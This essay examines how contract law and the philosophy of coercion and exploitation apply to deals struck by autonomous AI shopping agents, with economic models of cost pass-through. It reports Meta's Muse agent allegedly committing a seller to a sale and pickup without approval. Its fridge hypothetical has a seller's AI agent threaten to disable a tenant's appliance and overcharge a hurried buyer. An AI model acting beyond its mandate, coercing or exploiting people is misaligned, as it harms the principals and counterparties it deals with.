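# Legal limits on the contracts that autonomous AI agents may make

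## How software binds people to contracts and how law limits terms

An AI agent is software that plans and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some can now buy goods, book travel and negotiate prices, and in doing so they make contracts. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. One side offers definite terms, the other accepts them, and either can then sue if the other fails to perform. English and American law also require each side to give or promise something in exchange, though a token sum such as a dollar is enough.

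Courts have never enforced every agreement. They don't hold people to promises made under threat, and legislatures have added other limits, such as caps on interest rates and bans on selling alcohol to children. These limits, or restrictions, can ban a whole deal, ban one term or set a condition on how the parties make the deal. Legislators wrote most restrictions for people, who bargain slowly and one deal at a time. It is still unclear which restrictions should apply when software does the bargaining, whether software needs new ones, and who gains or loses from them. These questions matter most where one side has less money or a weaker agent.

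### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "agent". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains the computing sense by contrasting a language model, which produces text on request, with an agent, which makes a plan, uses tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, and carries out the plan with little human oversight.

In law, an agent is a person, such as a firm's purchasing manager, who has power to make contracts for someone else, called the principal. Kolt takes the standard American definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Agency arises when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty.

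Software cannot meet the second half of that definition because it is not a legal person. It cannot consent, owe loyalty, hold money or be sued. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) call AI agents "fundamentally software". They use agency law to specify the harms that engineers should design against, and think it is a mistake to apply its rules directly to programs.

The law therefore needs another way to bind users when a program clicks to agree. It uses attribution, the legal rule that determines whose act an automated system's act counts as. The act usually counts as that of whoever uses the system, including under the UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting. So an AI agent also has a principal, the person or firm that it acts for and that its agreements bind. Attribution applies to sellers as well as buyers. Desai and Riedl imagine a business whose software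 sells a product for half its value, and they cite a similar real case in which Air Canada was liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

Treating the program as a tool can disadvantage its user. When a human agent goes beyond instructions, the principal can often escape the deal, unless the principal had led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. If the principal escapes, the seller can claim against the agent. A program has no assets to claim against, but the company that runs it does. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood advise such companies to consider carefully whether they are acting as their customers' legal agents, because they would then owe fiduciary duties.

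### One purchase, step by step

A tenant with $400 in savings might ask an AI agent to replace a broken fridge. The purchase begins with a mandate, which is the tenant's instruction plus any limits the tenant sets. Torys' *Five Questions In-house Counsel Should Ask About Agentic Commerce* (2026), a Canadian law firm's guide, distinguishes purchases that the user authorises in advance from those that need the user's consent at the time. Walmart announced a version of both in October 2026. According to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the customer approves each purchase by default, but can instead let an agent spend up to a limit. The retailer's example limits were $50, $100 and $200, which are less than most fridges cost.

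A mandate always leaves things out. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent and whether it may delegate work to other agents. "Replace my fridge" also leaves out details, such as the size, the delivery date and whether a service contract is acceptable.

The agent next searches for products, which shopping agents in late 2026 do more freely than anything else, though not always well. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a trial in which the card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether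 the television had to work with games. Some shops also restrict agents. Gap and Coach let them look but not buy, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox*, while Amazon has blocked several outside agents and is in court with the start-up Perplexity over one of them.

In many legal systems, the price on a web page is only an invitation to make an offer. The buyer's order is the offer, and the seller accepts by confirming it. When two agents haggle, these roles can swap several times, since at common law each counter-offer cancels the offer before it. A record of what the parties finally agreed is therefore useful, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared technical standard for purchases through AI agents, provides one. As Torys explains, the merchant's system writes the price and the items into a cryptographic record, and the AI assistant or the user's digital wallet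 supplies the key that signs it on confirmation.

Products differ most over who does the accepting:

- Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys on its own once an item falls to a price the user has set, while Google's Universal Cart watches prices and stock at several shops but does not buy automatically, according to Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026), a Hungarian press report.
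- ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November for some paying US subscribers, requires a security check for every purchase.
- Muse, Meta's personal agent, asks for approval before completing a purchase but does some "low-risk" tasks without it, as described in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

A user's approval can still leave it unclear what an agent may agree to. Meta presents Muse as able to negotiate for its users, and Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports a complaint by Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard. According to Robb, Muse agreed to a deal and an evening pickup without his approval, and a buyer turned up at the building. Meta replied, according to Infostart, that the seller had authorised Muse to send messages in his name. The two accounts could both be true, because in practice permission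 to handle a conversation is easily broad enough to cover a promise made during it.

Payment is the best-guarded step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* explains that the user sees the merchant, the items and the total, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. A card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. Approving the payment does not guarantee that the shop has taken the order, and legally the seller may not yet have accepted the offer.

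In a dispute, Torys distinguishes an unauthorised purchase, such as fraud or an agent acting well beyond its instructions, from an unintended one, which the user did not want but which was a reasonable reading of the instructions. Retailers have begun to settle who is responsible in their own favour. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Target's terms now treat whatever an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by that shopper, which is attribution by contract. Walmart is more lenient. UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for AI agent shopping* reports that its ordinary returns procedure will apply when an agent acts differently from what the user expected. American Express covers some charges that result from agents' errors. A tenant with none of this cover might get little help from the usual protection against unauthorised card charges, because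 the tenant gave the agent permission to spend.

AI agents still spend small sums. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports figures from the payment company Stripe, whose Link wallet connects agents to users' money. Agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much.

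### The tools for limiting terms

A legislature or court that objects to a deal can treat the contract as void or voidable. A void contract, such as an agreement to commit a crime, never binds anyone. A voidable contract binds until the wronged party cancels it, so that party can keep a bargain that turned out well. Threats usually make a contract voidable, and some mistakes do too. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. Under the American rule, the customer could cancel only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract, caused her material harm, and was not a risk she bore. She would also have to show either that the hotel knew or should have known of the mistake, or that enforcing the booking would be unconscionable.

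The doctrine of unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract, usually one that was also made unfairly. An American court may refuse to enforce the whole contract, or may remove the offending term and enforce the rest. In European consumer law, removing the term is the normal remedy. Under a 1993 directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract remains binding if it can work without that term.

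Other restrictions regulate how people agree to a contract rather than its terms. A law can require the seller to disclose the full price, or the buyer to confirm the order. EU traders, for example, must label the final order button to show that pressing it means paying, and a customer who pressed an unlabelled button owes nothing. A rule like this depends on a person seeing the screen. For agents, Stern and Greenwood ask whether any purchase is final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long that chance should last.

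Fines penalize the trader without any buyer having to sue, which matters when each loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. In Britain the competition authority can fine a firm up to a tenth of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Finally, the law can bar some types of party from making a contract. Children cannot buy alcohol, and in the United States many private investments are open mainly to people above a certain income or wealth. A legislature could similarly exclude software by reserving some kinds of contract for people.

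Each of these tools works only to the extent that the parties cannot contract out of it. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For instance, the buyer under an American sales contract collects the goods from the seller's premises unless the contract names another place. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. Stern and Greenwood point to one in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted. Section 10(2) lets an individual undo a transaction that resulted from an error if the automated system gave no means of preventing or correcting the error, and no disclaimer can remove that right. Stern and Greenwood read the section as protecting users from their own shopping agents, but its wording covers only errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. They concede that the section's implications are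 largely untested.

Mandatory rules are most common in consumer contracts, where a private person deals with a business. The EU's 1993 directive covers only consumer contracts. Two businesses get more freedom, on the theory that each can read a contract or pay someone who can. Some countries, such as Australia, also protect small firms against unfair terms. Consumer status depends on the principal, so a tenant who buys a fridge for the kitchen is a consumer whether the tenant or a program places the order.

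### Four proposals for one fridge

Suppose now that the tenant's agent has found a seller, and that the seller also uses an agent. The seller's agent can propose any of the following:

- (a) It will disable another appliance that the tenant leases, without any right to do so, unless the tenant pays $900.
- (b) The tenant gets a fridge for $1, with a five-year service contract and a $600 fee for leaving early.
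- (c) The tenant pays $900 for a model that others buy for $500, because the seller's agent has inferred that the tenant is in a hurry.
- (d) The tenant pays $500 on ordinary terms.

Proposal (a) would produce a coercive agreement, one obtained by threatening to make the other party worse off than it is entitled to be. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation with which the proposal is compared. The tenant is entitled to keep using the leased appliance, so losing it for refusing to pay would leave the tenant worse off than the baseline. The baseline would be harder to determine if the tenant had stopped paying rent on the appliance and the lease allowed the owner to switch it off.

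Proposal (b) is dependency-creating, meaning that it makes leaving so costly that the other party can later dictate terms. A party's switching cost is what it loses by moving to another supplier. Here it is at least $600, or one and a half times the tenant's savings. A seller who knows this can neglect repairs or raise any charge that the contract leaves open. If a law struck out the fee, however, the seller would have reason to ask more than $1 for the fridge. The part of a restriction's cost that sellers recover by raising other prices is called the pass-through.

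Nobody threatens anyone in (c), and the seller did not break the fridge. The tenant can refuse and be no worse off than before the conversation began. The agreement is unfair in that its price or terms are grossly one-sided, here by $400 on a $500 fridge. It also matters how the seller's agent learned that the tenant was in a hurry. Perhaps the tenant's agent asked for same-day delivery before it asked the price, which a better negotiator would have avoided. The capability gap is the difference in bargaining ability between the agents on the two sides of a deal.

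The labels can overlap, since a service contract at several times the usual rate would make (b) unfair as well as dependency-creating. The tenant's $400 is $100 short of the price of (d), the ordinary deal. Only (b) is affordable on the day, and an agent told to find the lowest price would take it. In Torys' terms, that purchase might be unintended but would be hard to call unauthorised.

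## Arguments for and against barring agreements people consent to

The tenant could accept any of the four proposals, and on one view the law should not bar a deal that the tenant has accepted. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of that view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the only good reason to compel people is to protect others. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Anyone who wants to bar a deal that an adult has accepted must either defend paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, or find another ground.

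Refusing to enforce a contract is milder than banning it, and so easier to justify, because the state only withholds its help. But it gives little protection to a tenant who bought a fridge from a seller that can switch it off remotely, without going to court.

### Coercion and the choice of baseline

A person who yields to a threat may still have chosen to, so coercion is a less obvious ground for barring an agreement than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts that Thomas Hobbes held a promise made in fear for one's life to be valid unless the law forbids it, and that Aquinas thought an act done from fear of violence could still be voluntary. Someone who pays a robber, for example, has usually compared the options and picked the better one. If the payment should not stand, the reason must be what the robber did to those options.

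Most later writers start from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which lists the conditions under which one person coerces another. In simplified form, (a) meets all of them if the tenant pays. The seller wants to stop the tenant from refusing, so it announces that a refusal will bring a consequence that makes refusing less attractive. The tenant believes this and pays, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

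But an ordinary shop does much the same when it tells a customer that they won't get a fridge unless they pay. Threats and offers have the same logical form, so we need something outside the proposal to tell them apart. The usual method is to compare the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with the baseline. In (d) that half is "no payment, no fridge", which leaves the tenant no worse off than before, so (d) is an offer. In (a) it is "no payment, and your other appliance stops working", which leaves the recipient worse off, so (a) is a threat.

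Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of those words can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls the statistical and the moral baseline. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, then one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes it a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses a case where his rule selects the statistical baseline instead. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. Morally the dealer should supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick counted the new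 demand as a threat.

The choice of baseline would affect (a) if the practice became common. Suppose sellers' software regularly disabled the appliances of people who turned it down. Losing an appliance would then be normal, so a seller that left the tenant's appliance working in exchange for $900 would be making an offer under the statistical baseline. The practice would count as less coercive the more often sellers did it. A program could estimate this baseline from sales records far more easily than it could work out who is entitled to what, so engineers might well be tempted to use it.

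Nozick's rule avoids this result because the tenant prefers the moral baseline. But relying on preferences is awkward. If they decided every case, as Michael Gorr proposed, cutting off electricity to people who don't pay would count as coercion, because customers would prefer to get it free.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) sets two conditions for coercion instead of relying on preferences. The proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means violating a right, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Proposal (a) meets the first condition because the lease entitles the tenant to the appliance. It may also meet the second if the tenant would lose a heater in January, but a tenant who would lose a toaster can refuse and sue. Kiener similarly argues that a threat to break someone's windows is wrongful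 but may not be serious enough to invalidate consent to a contract, since the victim might escape the threat in another way or claim compensation afterwards.

If the tenant is behind with the rent and the lease lets the owner switch the appliance off, the tenant is no longer entitled to have it working, so the owner's proposal to switch it off no longer seems to be a threat. Yet it still seems wrong for the owner to overlook the arrears only if the tenant buys a $500 fridge for $900. Kiener explains that some theorists treat this like blackmail. A person may legitimately report a crime, but not use the prospect of a report to extract an unrelated favour.

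Critics complain that definitions like Wertheimer's are circular. If a proposal is coercive only when it would wrong someone, coercion cannot explain why the proposal is wrong. David Zimmerman argued in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) that coercion is not an essentially moral concept, and it does seem natural to say that a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, and is right to do so. Zimmerman may be right about the word, but a court has to decide whether an agreement is binding. Defenders of non-moral definitions often admit that they need some value judgement to say when coercion invalidates consent, so a court needs entitlements, or something like them, under either kind of definition.

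In Zimmerman's main example, an employer offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island and also prevents anyone from building boats. Zimmerman called the offer coercive because the worker could have done better without the employer's interference. A seller that secretly blocked the tenant's agent from reaching rival shops, and then asked for $900, would be acting like that employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in the blocking rather than the offer, but either description gives a court a reason to undo the sale.

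Proposal (c) as it stands involves no blocking. Others pay $500, so the proposal departs from what normally happens, but a merchant who raises a price is only making a poorer offer. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) says Harry Frankfurt used that example against Nozick's baseline. If the law should bar (c), it should be for some reason other than coercion.

### Unfair deals that help both sides

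Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that the victim can gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is overcharged but still far better off than without the water.

Proposal (c) has the same structure. Suppose having a working fridge today is worth $1,200 to the tenant, and the fridge costs the seller $450. At the proposed $900, the tenant gains $300 and the seller $450. At the usual $500, the tenant would gain $700 and the seller $50. So (c) leaves the tenant better off than with no deal, but $400 worse off than at the usual price.

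Calling a price unfair because the seller's share of the gain is too large gives odd results. An equal split of the $750 gain would put the price at $825, which makes the ordinary price of $500 unfair to the seller. It would also let sellers charge more to people in greater need, so $1,025 would be a fair price for someone who valued the fridge at $1,600. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem has the same feature. It is the price *p* that maximises the product of the two gains, (1,200 − *p*)(*p* − 450), which is again $825 if each side values every dollar equally. The solution also takes the parties' starting positions as given, even where one of them is desperate because of a burglary. An equal-split test would also mean that the hiker is exploiting the water seller, because his life is worth perhaps $1 million to him and he keeps 99.9% of the gain.

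Wertheimer instead defined the fair price as what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or vulnerability. John Locke had reached a similar view in 1695. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there faced the higher price. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that generally sells for 100. By this test the tenant should pay $500, although $900 would be fair if a general shortage raised the price to that level for everyone.

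The test is somewhat too broad, since not every pressure makes a price unfair. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich than someone who remembered, but has little reason to complain. Both the degree of pressure and its source matter. A tenant whose fridge failed without warning in a heatwave has a stronger complaint than one who ignored the warning light for a month.

The non-worseness claim is an objection to all these arguments. The seller had every right not to deal with the tenant, and nobody would have blamed it for closing early that day. The deal at $900 makes both of them better off, the tenant agrees to it and nobody else suffers, so on this view it cannot be worse than no deal. Defenders of sweatshops and of steep prices after disasters rely on this reasoning. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* points out that Wertheimer, who is often cited for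 the claim, rejected it.

One reply to the non-worseness claim is that refusing to deal is worse than it looks, which is plausible for water in a desert but much less so for fridges. A better reply is that a right not to deal at all does not include a right to deal on any terms. A café owner may close for the day but may not open and charge customers of one race double, even if those customers still think the meal is worth the money. The tenant's complaint is about how (c) compares with the deal other people get, while the non-worseness claim compares (c) only with no deal.

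Even if the seller does wrong, the state may not be justified in intervening, which Wertheimer treated as a separate question. He saw a case for intervening where a monopolist would still profit at a lower price, because a ban on charging $900 should then produce a sale at $500. In a competitive market the ban would achieve nothing, because sellers would have no spare profit to give up. Most people also accept a mild form of paternalism, such as requiring the seller to disclose the usual price. If the tenant does not know that others pay $500, disclosure corrects the mistake without overriding anyone's judgement.

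Stone (2024), in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, adds that if rescuers at sea could charge whatever a sinking ship would pay, shipowners might spend too much on safety equipment to avoid needing rescue. Courts have long refused to enforce extortionate rescue bargains. By the same reasoning, if sellers may charge more to buyers in a hurry, buyers will pay for agents that are good at hiding their urgency, and sellers will pay for agents that are good at detecting it. This spending is wasteful because it doesn't improve the product being sold.

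### Using contract law to redistribute

Banning exploitation does not remove the poverty that made it possible. Allen Wood warned that a ban alone can leave vulnerable people worse off than the exploitation did, and suggested redistribution as another remedy. Governments usually redistribute wealth through taxes and benefits, but Anthony Kronman argued in *Contract Law and Distributive Justice* (1980) that contract law can be used for some redistribution too.

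Kronman argued against libertarians, who want the state to enforce voluntary agreements and never to use contract law to redistribute wealth. He replied that nobody can decide which agreements are voluntary without taking a view on distribution. In nearly every deal, one side has some advantage in strength, knowledge or money. The law lets people profit from some advantages and not from others. For example, a buyer may use better market research but may not threaten the seller with a gun. Liberty alone does not explain where the law draws this line, because each side can claim that its own liberty is at stake. Kronman proposed that the law should permit a kind of advantage-taking if the people who are taken advantage of are better off in the long run than they would be under a prohibition.

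By that test, sellers should probably be allowed to profit from finding out what people want, since buyers get better products. It is harder to see how hurried buyers gain from sellers who are good at spotting them, unless competition returns the extra profit as lower prices on their other purchases. Kronman went further and argued that if contract rules affect the distribution of wealth anyway, legislators may choose them partly for that effect, as they do with minimum wages and caps on interest. He thought contract law was sometimes a cheaper and less intrusive way to redistribute wealth than taxation, though not always a better one.

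Richard Epstein had already given a libertarian answer in *Unconscionability* (1975). He agreed that courts should refuse to enforce agreements obtained by fraud or duress, or from people unable to look after their own interests. One of his examples of duress resembles (a), with a cleaner who finishes the job and then keeps the clothes until the customer pays more than the agreed price. But where the bargaining was sound, Epstein wanted courts to leave the terms alone. He argued that a seller who loses one term will change another, and the customer will have one option fewer. This hurts people with little money most, because they already have the fewest options. *Mistaken Judicial Activism* (1985), an economist's article on limits to creditors' remedies, similarly argues that a court leaves both parties worse off when it forces them to change their terms, because they could have chosen the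 new terms themselves and did not.

This argument is strong about (b), since the $1 price would probably disappear along with the exit fee and a tenant with $400 would go without. It is much weaker about (c), because the tenant never turned down the $500 price and may not have known it existed.

Even people who sympathise with Kronman's aim doubt that contract rules can achieve it. *Precontractual Justice* calls such efforts laudable but finds severe difficulties in pursuing them through contract. Stone notes that firms may become less willing to deal with poor people if courts void or rewrite their contracts, and that whether this happens is partly a question for economic models. But Stone also points out that leaving redistribution to taxes and benefits makes sense only if the responsible institutions are willing and able to redistribute.

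The poorer party to a deal can have the upper hand. In *Alaska Packers Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen who briefly had their employer at a disadvantage went on strike and won a promise of higher pay, which the court refused to enforce. Stone questions that result if the original wage reflected an unjust distribution, since the higher wage may have been closer to what the fishermen were owed. A tenant whose agent outwitted a large retailer would be in a similar position, and a rule against pressing an advantage would also apply to the tenant.

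### Giving up the freedom to leave

Proposal (b) threatens nobody, and it is the only one the tenant can afford. The objection is to what the tenant gives up later. In *On Liberty*, Mill considered the extreme case of a man who sells himself into slavery. By doing so, the man gives up all future use of his liberty, so respect for his liberty is no longer a reason to leave his choice alone. Mill thought the law was right to treat such a contract as void, and added that the reasoning applied much more widely.

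It is hard to say which agreements the law should bar for giving up freedom, since every binding contract gives up some. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) has a better argument for legal limits in the milder cases. People usually judge their own interests best because they judge from experience, but someone who decides irrevocably what will suit them years from now, before trying it, lacks that experience. Mill wanted the law to be wary of such commitments and to release people who could show good cause to an impartial authority. The tenant in (b) has no experience of this seller's repairs and is committing to five years of them. But the tenant can end the contract for $600, so Mill's argument supports release for good cause, such as repeated failure to repair,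 more than a ban.

Margaret Jane Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) is about what is sold rather than how long the commitment lasts. She argued that some things, including sex and babies, are so closely tied to who a person is that pricing them damages how people understand themselves and each other. She would allow work and housing to be sold, but under rules that protect what people value in them besides money. A fridge is an ordinary commodity, so her argument hardly applies to (b). It would matter more if the seller wanted something personal in exchange, such as recordings from the tenant's kitchen.

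Radin also recognised the main difficulty with such bans, which she called a double bind. People often sell intimate things because they are poor. Permitting the sale may degrade them, while forbidding it denies them money they need. She thought a state was especially hard to defend if it banned a sale because poverty had forced the seller into it, but then did nothing about the poverty.

Republicans, in the philosophical sense that goes back to Rome, think the wrong lies in being in someone else's power. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) calls this domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. In *The Tale of the Slave* (1974), Nozick describes nine stages in which a cruel master becomes milder, allows the slaves more freedom and finally gives them votes, and he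 asks which change ended the slavery. Nozick meant this as a challenge to democratic government, but it also illustrates why kindness alone does not end domination.

The $600 cost of leaving roughly measures the seller's power over the tenant in (b). A tenant who considers only money will put up with slow repairs and higher charges until the total loss exceeds $600. A decent seller may never delay repairs or raise charges, but the tenant still has a reason to avoid annoying it.

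This argument may condemn too many agreements, because every shop has some power over a customer who needs something. Richard Arneson raised this objection to Nicholas Vrousalis's view that exploitation is a way of getting rich through domination. Someone who sells a hungry person a sandwich at a fair price profits from that person's need but does nothing wrong. That seems to be because the hungry person can usually buy food elsewhere. Joan McGregor's account of coercion by bargaining power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as deserving more attention, reflects this difference. On her account, the weaker party must depend on the stronger, for example by having nobody else to deal with, and the stronger must influence whether some serious harm occurs.

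On this view, (b) can be fixed rather than banned. The seller's power comes from combining the exit fee with the freedom to change the charges and the service. If the contract fixed every charge and gave the tenant a practical way to enforce repairs, the $600 fee would be mostly a deferred payment for the fridge. Alternatively, the fee could fall each month as the seller recovers its costs. Either change would probably preserve something close to the $1 offer, which would largely answer Epstein's complaint about lost options.

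### What delegation changes

Philosophers made these arguments about people who bargain for themselves, not through software.

Theories that define coercion by pressure on the bargainer are the hardest to apply when software does the bargaining. Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the victim acts on it, whether or not doing so is reasonable. Joel Feinberg judged coercion by how unwelcome the victim finds the alternatives and how much pressure the victim feels. An agent that receives proposal (a) has no will for a threat to overpower. It compares losing an appliance with paying $900 and accepts or refuses, perhaps while the tenant is asleep. If the agent accepts, the tenant owes $900, even though it is hard to identify anyone who was coerced under either theory.

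Theories based on entitlement work better here. The tenant's right to the leased appliance does not depend on who received the threat, so (a) still meets Wertheimer's first condition. His second condition now concerns the tenant's alternatives, including whether the agent could have stopped and asked. Theories that focus on the coercer also still apply. Mitchell Berman, for example, holds that a coercive threat is wrongful if carrying it out would be wrongful, and disabling the tenant's appliance is just as wrong when the warning went to a program. Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts theories that focus on the coercer with most work since Nozick, which explains coercion by the change in the victim's situation.

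Delegation also weakens the case for leaving (b) and (c) alone, because that case rests on consent. The non-worseness claim covers only consensual deals, and the tenant consented to the agent's mandate but not to the exit fee, which only the agent saw. Mill's objection to compulsion loses force too, because a rule that stops an agent from accepting a $600 exit fee does not override any decision the tenant has made about exit fees.

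A defender of free contract can answer that delegating is itself a choice. People who hire a human buyer accept some risk of bad purchases to save time, and a tenant might sensibly do the same with software. This argument is good where the tenant knew roughly what the agent might accept, and stronger where the mandate mentions the term. A tenant who has written "exit fees are fine up to $600" has consented to (b) in most important respects.

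That favours default rules, which the tenant could set aside in the mandate. Mill's argument about child labour suggests that a default may not be enough. He argued that children should not be permitted to work excessive hours because, if they were permitted to, someone could always compel them to. If a mandate can waive protection against exit fees, sellers may refuse to deal with any agent that lacks the waiver, and tenants will then grant it as routinely as they now accept terms they have not read. A mandatory rule prevents that, but it also stops the tenant who really does want the $1 fridge.

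Arguments about the principal's outcome barely change, since the tenant still pays the money and is still bound for five years. The case is harder when the tenant chose a weak agent. Benjamin Ferguson has pointed out that a duty to spare the vulnerable gives people a reason to take risks, and a tenant who expected courts to undo bad purchases might pick the cheapest agent available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Serena Olsaretti's answer to this kind of worry, which is that holding people responsible for a choice does not settle how much they should lose by it. The law could make the tenant bear some of the cost of a poor agent without allowing a $400 overcharge on a $500 fridge. It could also let a tenant who could not afford a better agent bear less of that cost.

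When the seller delegates, it is harder to find someone to blame. Ferguson counts a deal as exploitation only if the party making an unfair gain believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other party. A program that sets rents may have no such belief, and its owner may never have heard of the tenant. But Stone argues that people have a duty not to exploit weaknesses they had reason to know about, even if they did not know about them. A firm that uses software to find customers in a hurry has every reason to know about that weakness.

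## What economic models predict for rich and poor parties

Epstein's warning that a seller who loses one term will change another comes true in some economic models but not in others. The result depends largely on who was paying under the old term and how much competition the seller faces.

### Passing on the cost of a protection

If a rule makes sellers replace broken fridges free of charge, at an average cost of $20 per fridge sold, competing sellers raise the price by about $20, because they earn little more than they need to stay in business. Craswell, in *Promises and Prices*, treats this pass-through as the usual result of any rule that raises what sellers expect to pay for breaking contracts. One exception is a penalty for something sellers can avoid doing at no cost, since a seller who never pays it has nothing to pass on. Proposal (a), the threat to disable the tenant's other appliance,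 is close to this case, so a ban on such threats should barely affect ordinary prices. Craswell thinks cases that fit the exception exactly are rare, though, because sellers can't be certain which breaches a court will later call wilful.

Buyers can gain even when sellers pass on the whole cost. If free replacement is worth $30 to a buyer and adds $20 to the price, the buyer is $10 better off. Craswell complains that judges sometimes treat any price rise as a loss to buyers.

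The size of the price rise can mislead too, because a large rise may be a sign that buyers value the protection. This problem is close to the subject of Craswell's earlier *Passing on the Costs of Legal Rules* (1991). Suppose a protection costs the seller *c* per sale and is worth *v* to every buyer. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve raises its price by (*v* + *c*)/2, which leaves each buyer better off by (*v* − *c*)/2. If *v* is $30 and *c* is $20, the price rises by $25, more than the protection costs, but buyers still gain $5. If *v* is only $10, the price rises by $15 and buyers lose $5.

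Poorer buyers pay the same price increase as richer ones for a protection they may value less. Free replacement might be worth $30 to a family with savings and $10 to one that needs the cash for rent. In a competitive market both pay $20 more, so the first family gains $10 and the second loses $10. Well-informed businesses may not need the protection at all. Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, argue that legal rules on procedural terms already stop sophisticated firms from contracting efficiently. They would repeal those rules or turn them into defaults.

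### An exit fee that only some customers pay

Banning a contract term helps poorer buyers if the term costs them more than it costs everyone else. For example, suppose a service costs $200 per customer to provide, competition removes all profit, and the contract includes a $100 exit fee. Half the customers have agents good enough to avoid the fee, perhaps by cancelling on the right day, and the other half pay it. The seller collects an average of $50 per customer in fees, so the price is $150. Customers with strong agents pay $150 in total, and customers with weak agents pay $250.

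If a law bans the fee, everyone pays $200. Sellers pass on the full $50 they lose, but each customer with a weak agent is still $50 better off, at the expense of customers with strong agents.

The result changes with the share of customers who have weak agents:

| Share with weak agents | Price with the fee | Total paid with a weak agent | Saving from a ban, weak agent | Loss from a ban, strong agent |
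|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $190 | $290 | $90 | $10 |
| 50% | $150 | $250 | $50 | $50 |
| 90% | $110 | $210 | $10 | $90 |

When nearly everyone has a weak agent, the fees mostly fund those same customers' discount, so a ban mostly just moves the cost to the start. That can still harm customers who are short of cash. In the case where half the agents are weak, suppose some customers with weak agents have only $170. They can pay $150 now and leave the fee for later, but they can't pay $200 now, so the ban stops them from buying.

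Whether this hurts them depends on how much they value the service. Someone who values it at $300 loses the $50 they would have gained even after paying the fee. Someone who values it at $220 and did not foresee the fee avoids a $30 loss. The clearest losers are people with little money but a strong agent, because they were getting the service for $150 and now can't get it at all. Credit would help both groups. A customer with a weak agent who pays $170 now and $40 later, including $10 for the loan, spends $210, which is still less than the $250 total with the fee.

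### Why competition leaves hidden fees in place

A rival that advertises a price of $200 with no exit fee might not win over the customers who are paying $250. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why. In its example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and other extras that they did not think about when booking and that cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80.

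A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's charges for them. Transparent still gets no customers, because guests who understand Hilton's prices can stay there and avoid the extras by bringing a phone or taking a taxi. Including $10 for the inconvenience, Hilton's room costs them $90, compared with $100 at Transparent. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching customers to avoid the extras makes them less profitable to every hotel, so no hotel has a reason to do it, even if advertising is free.

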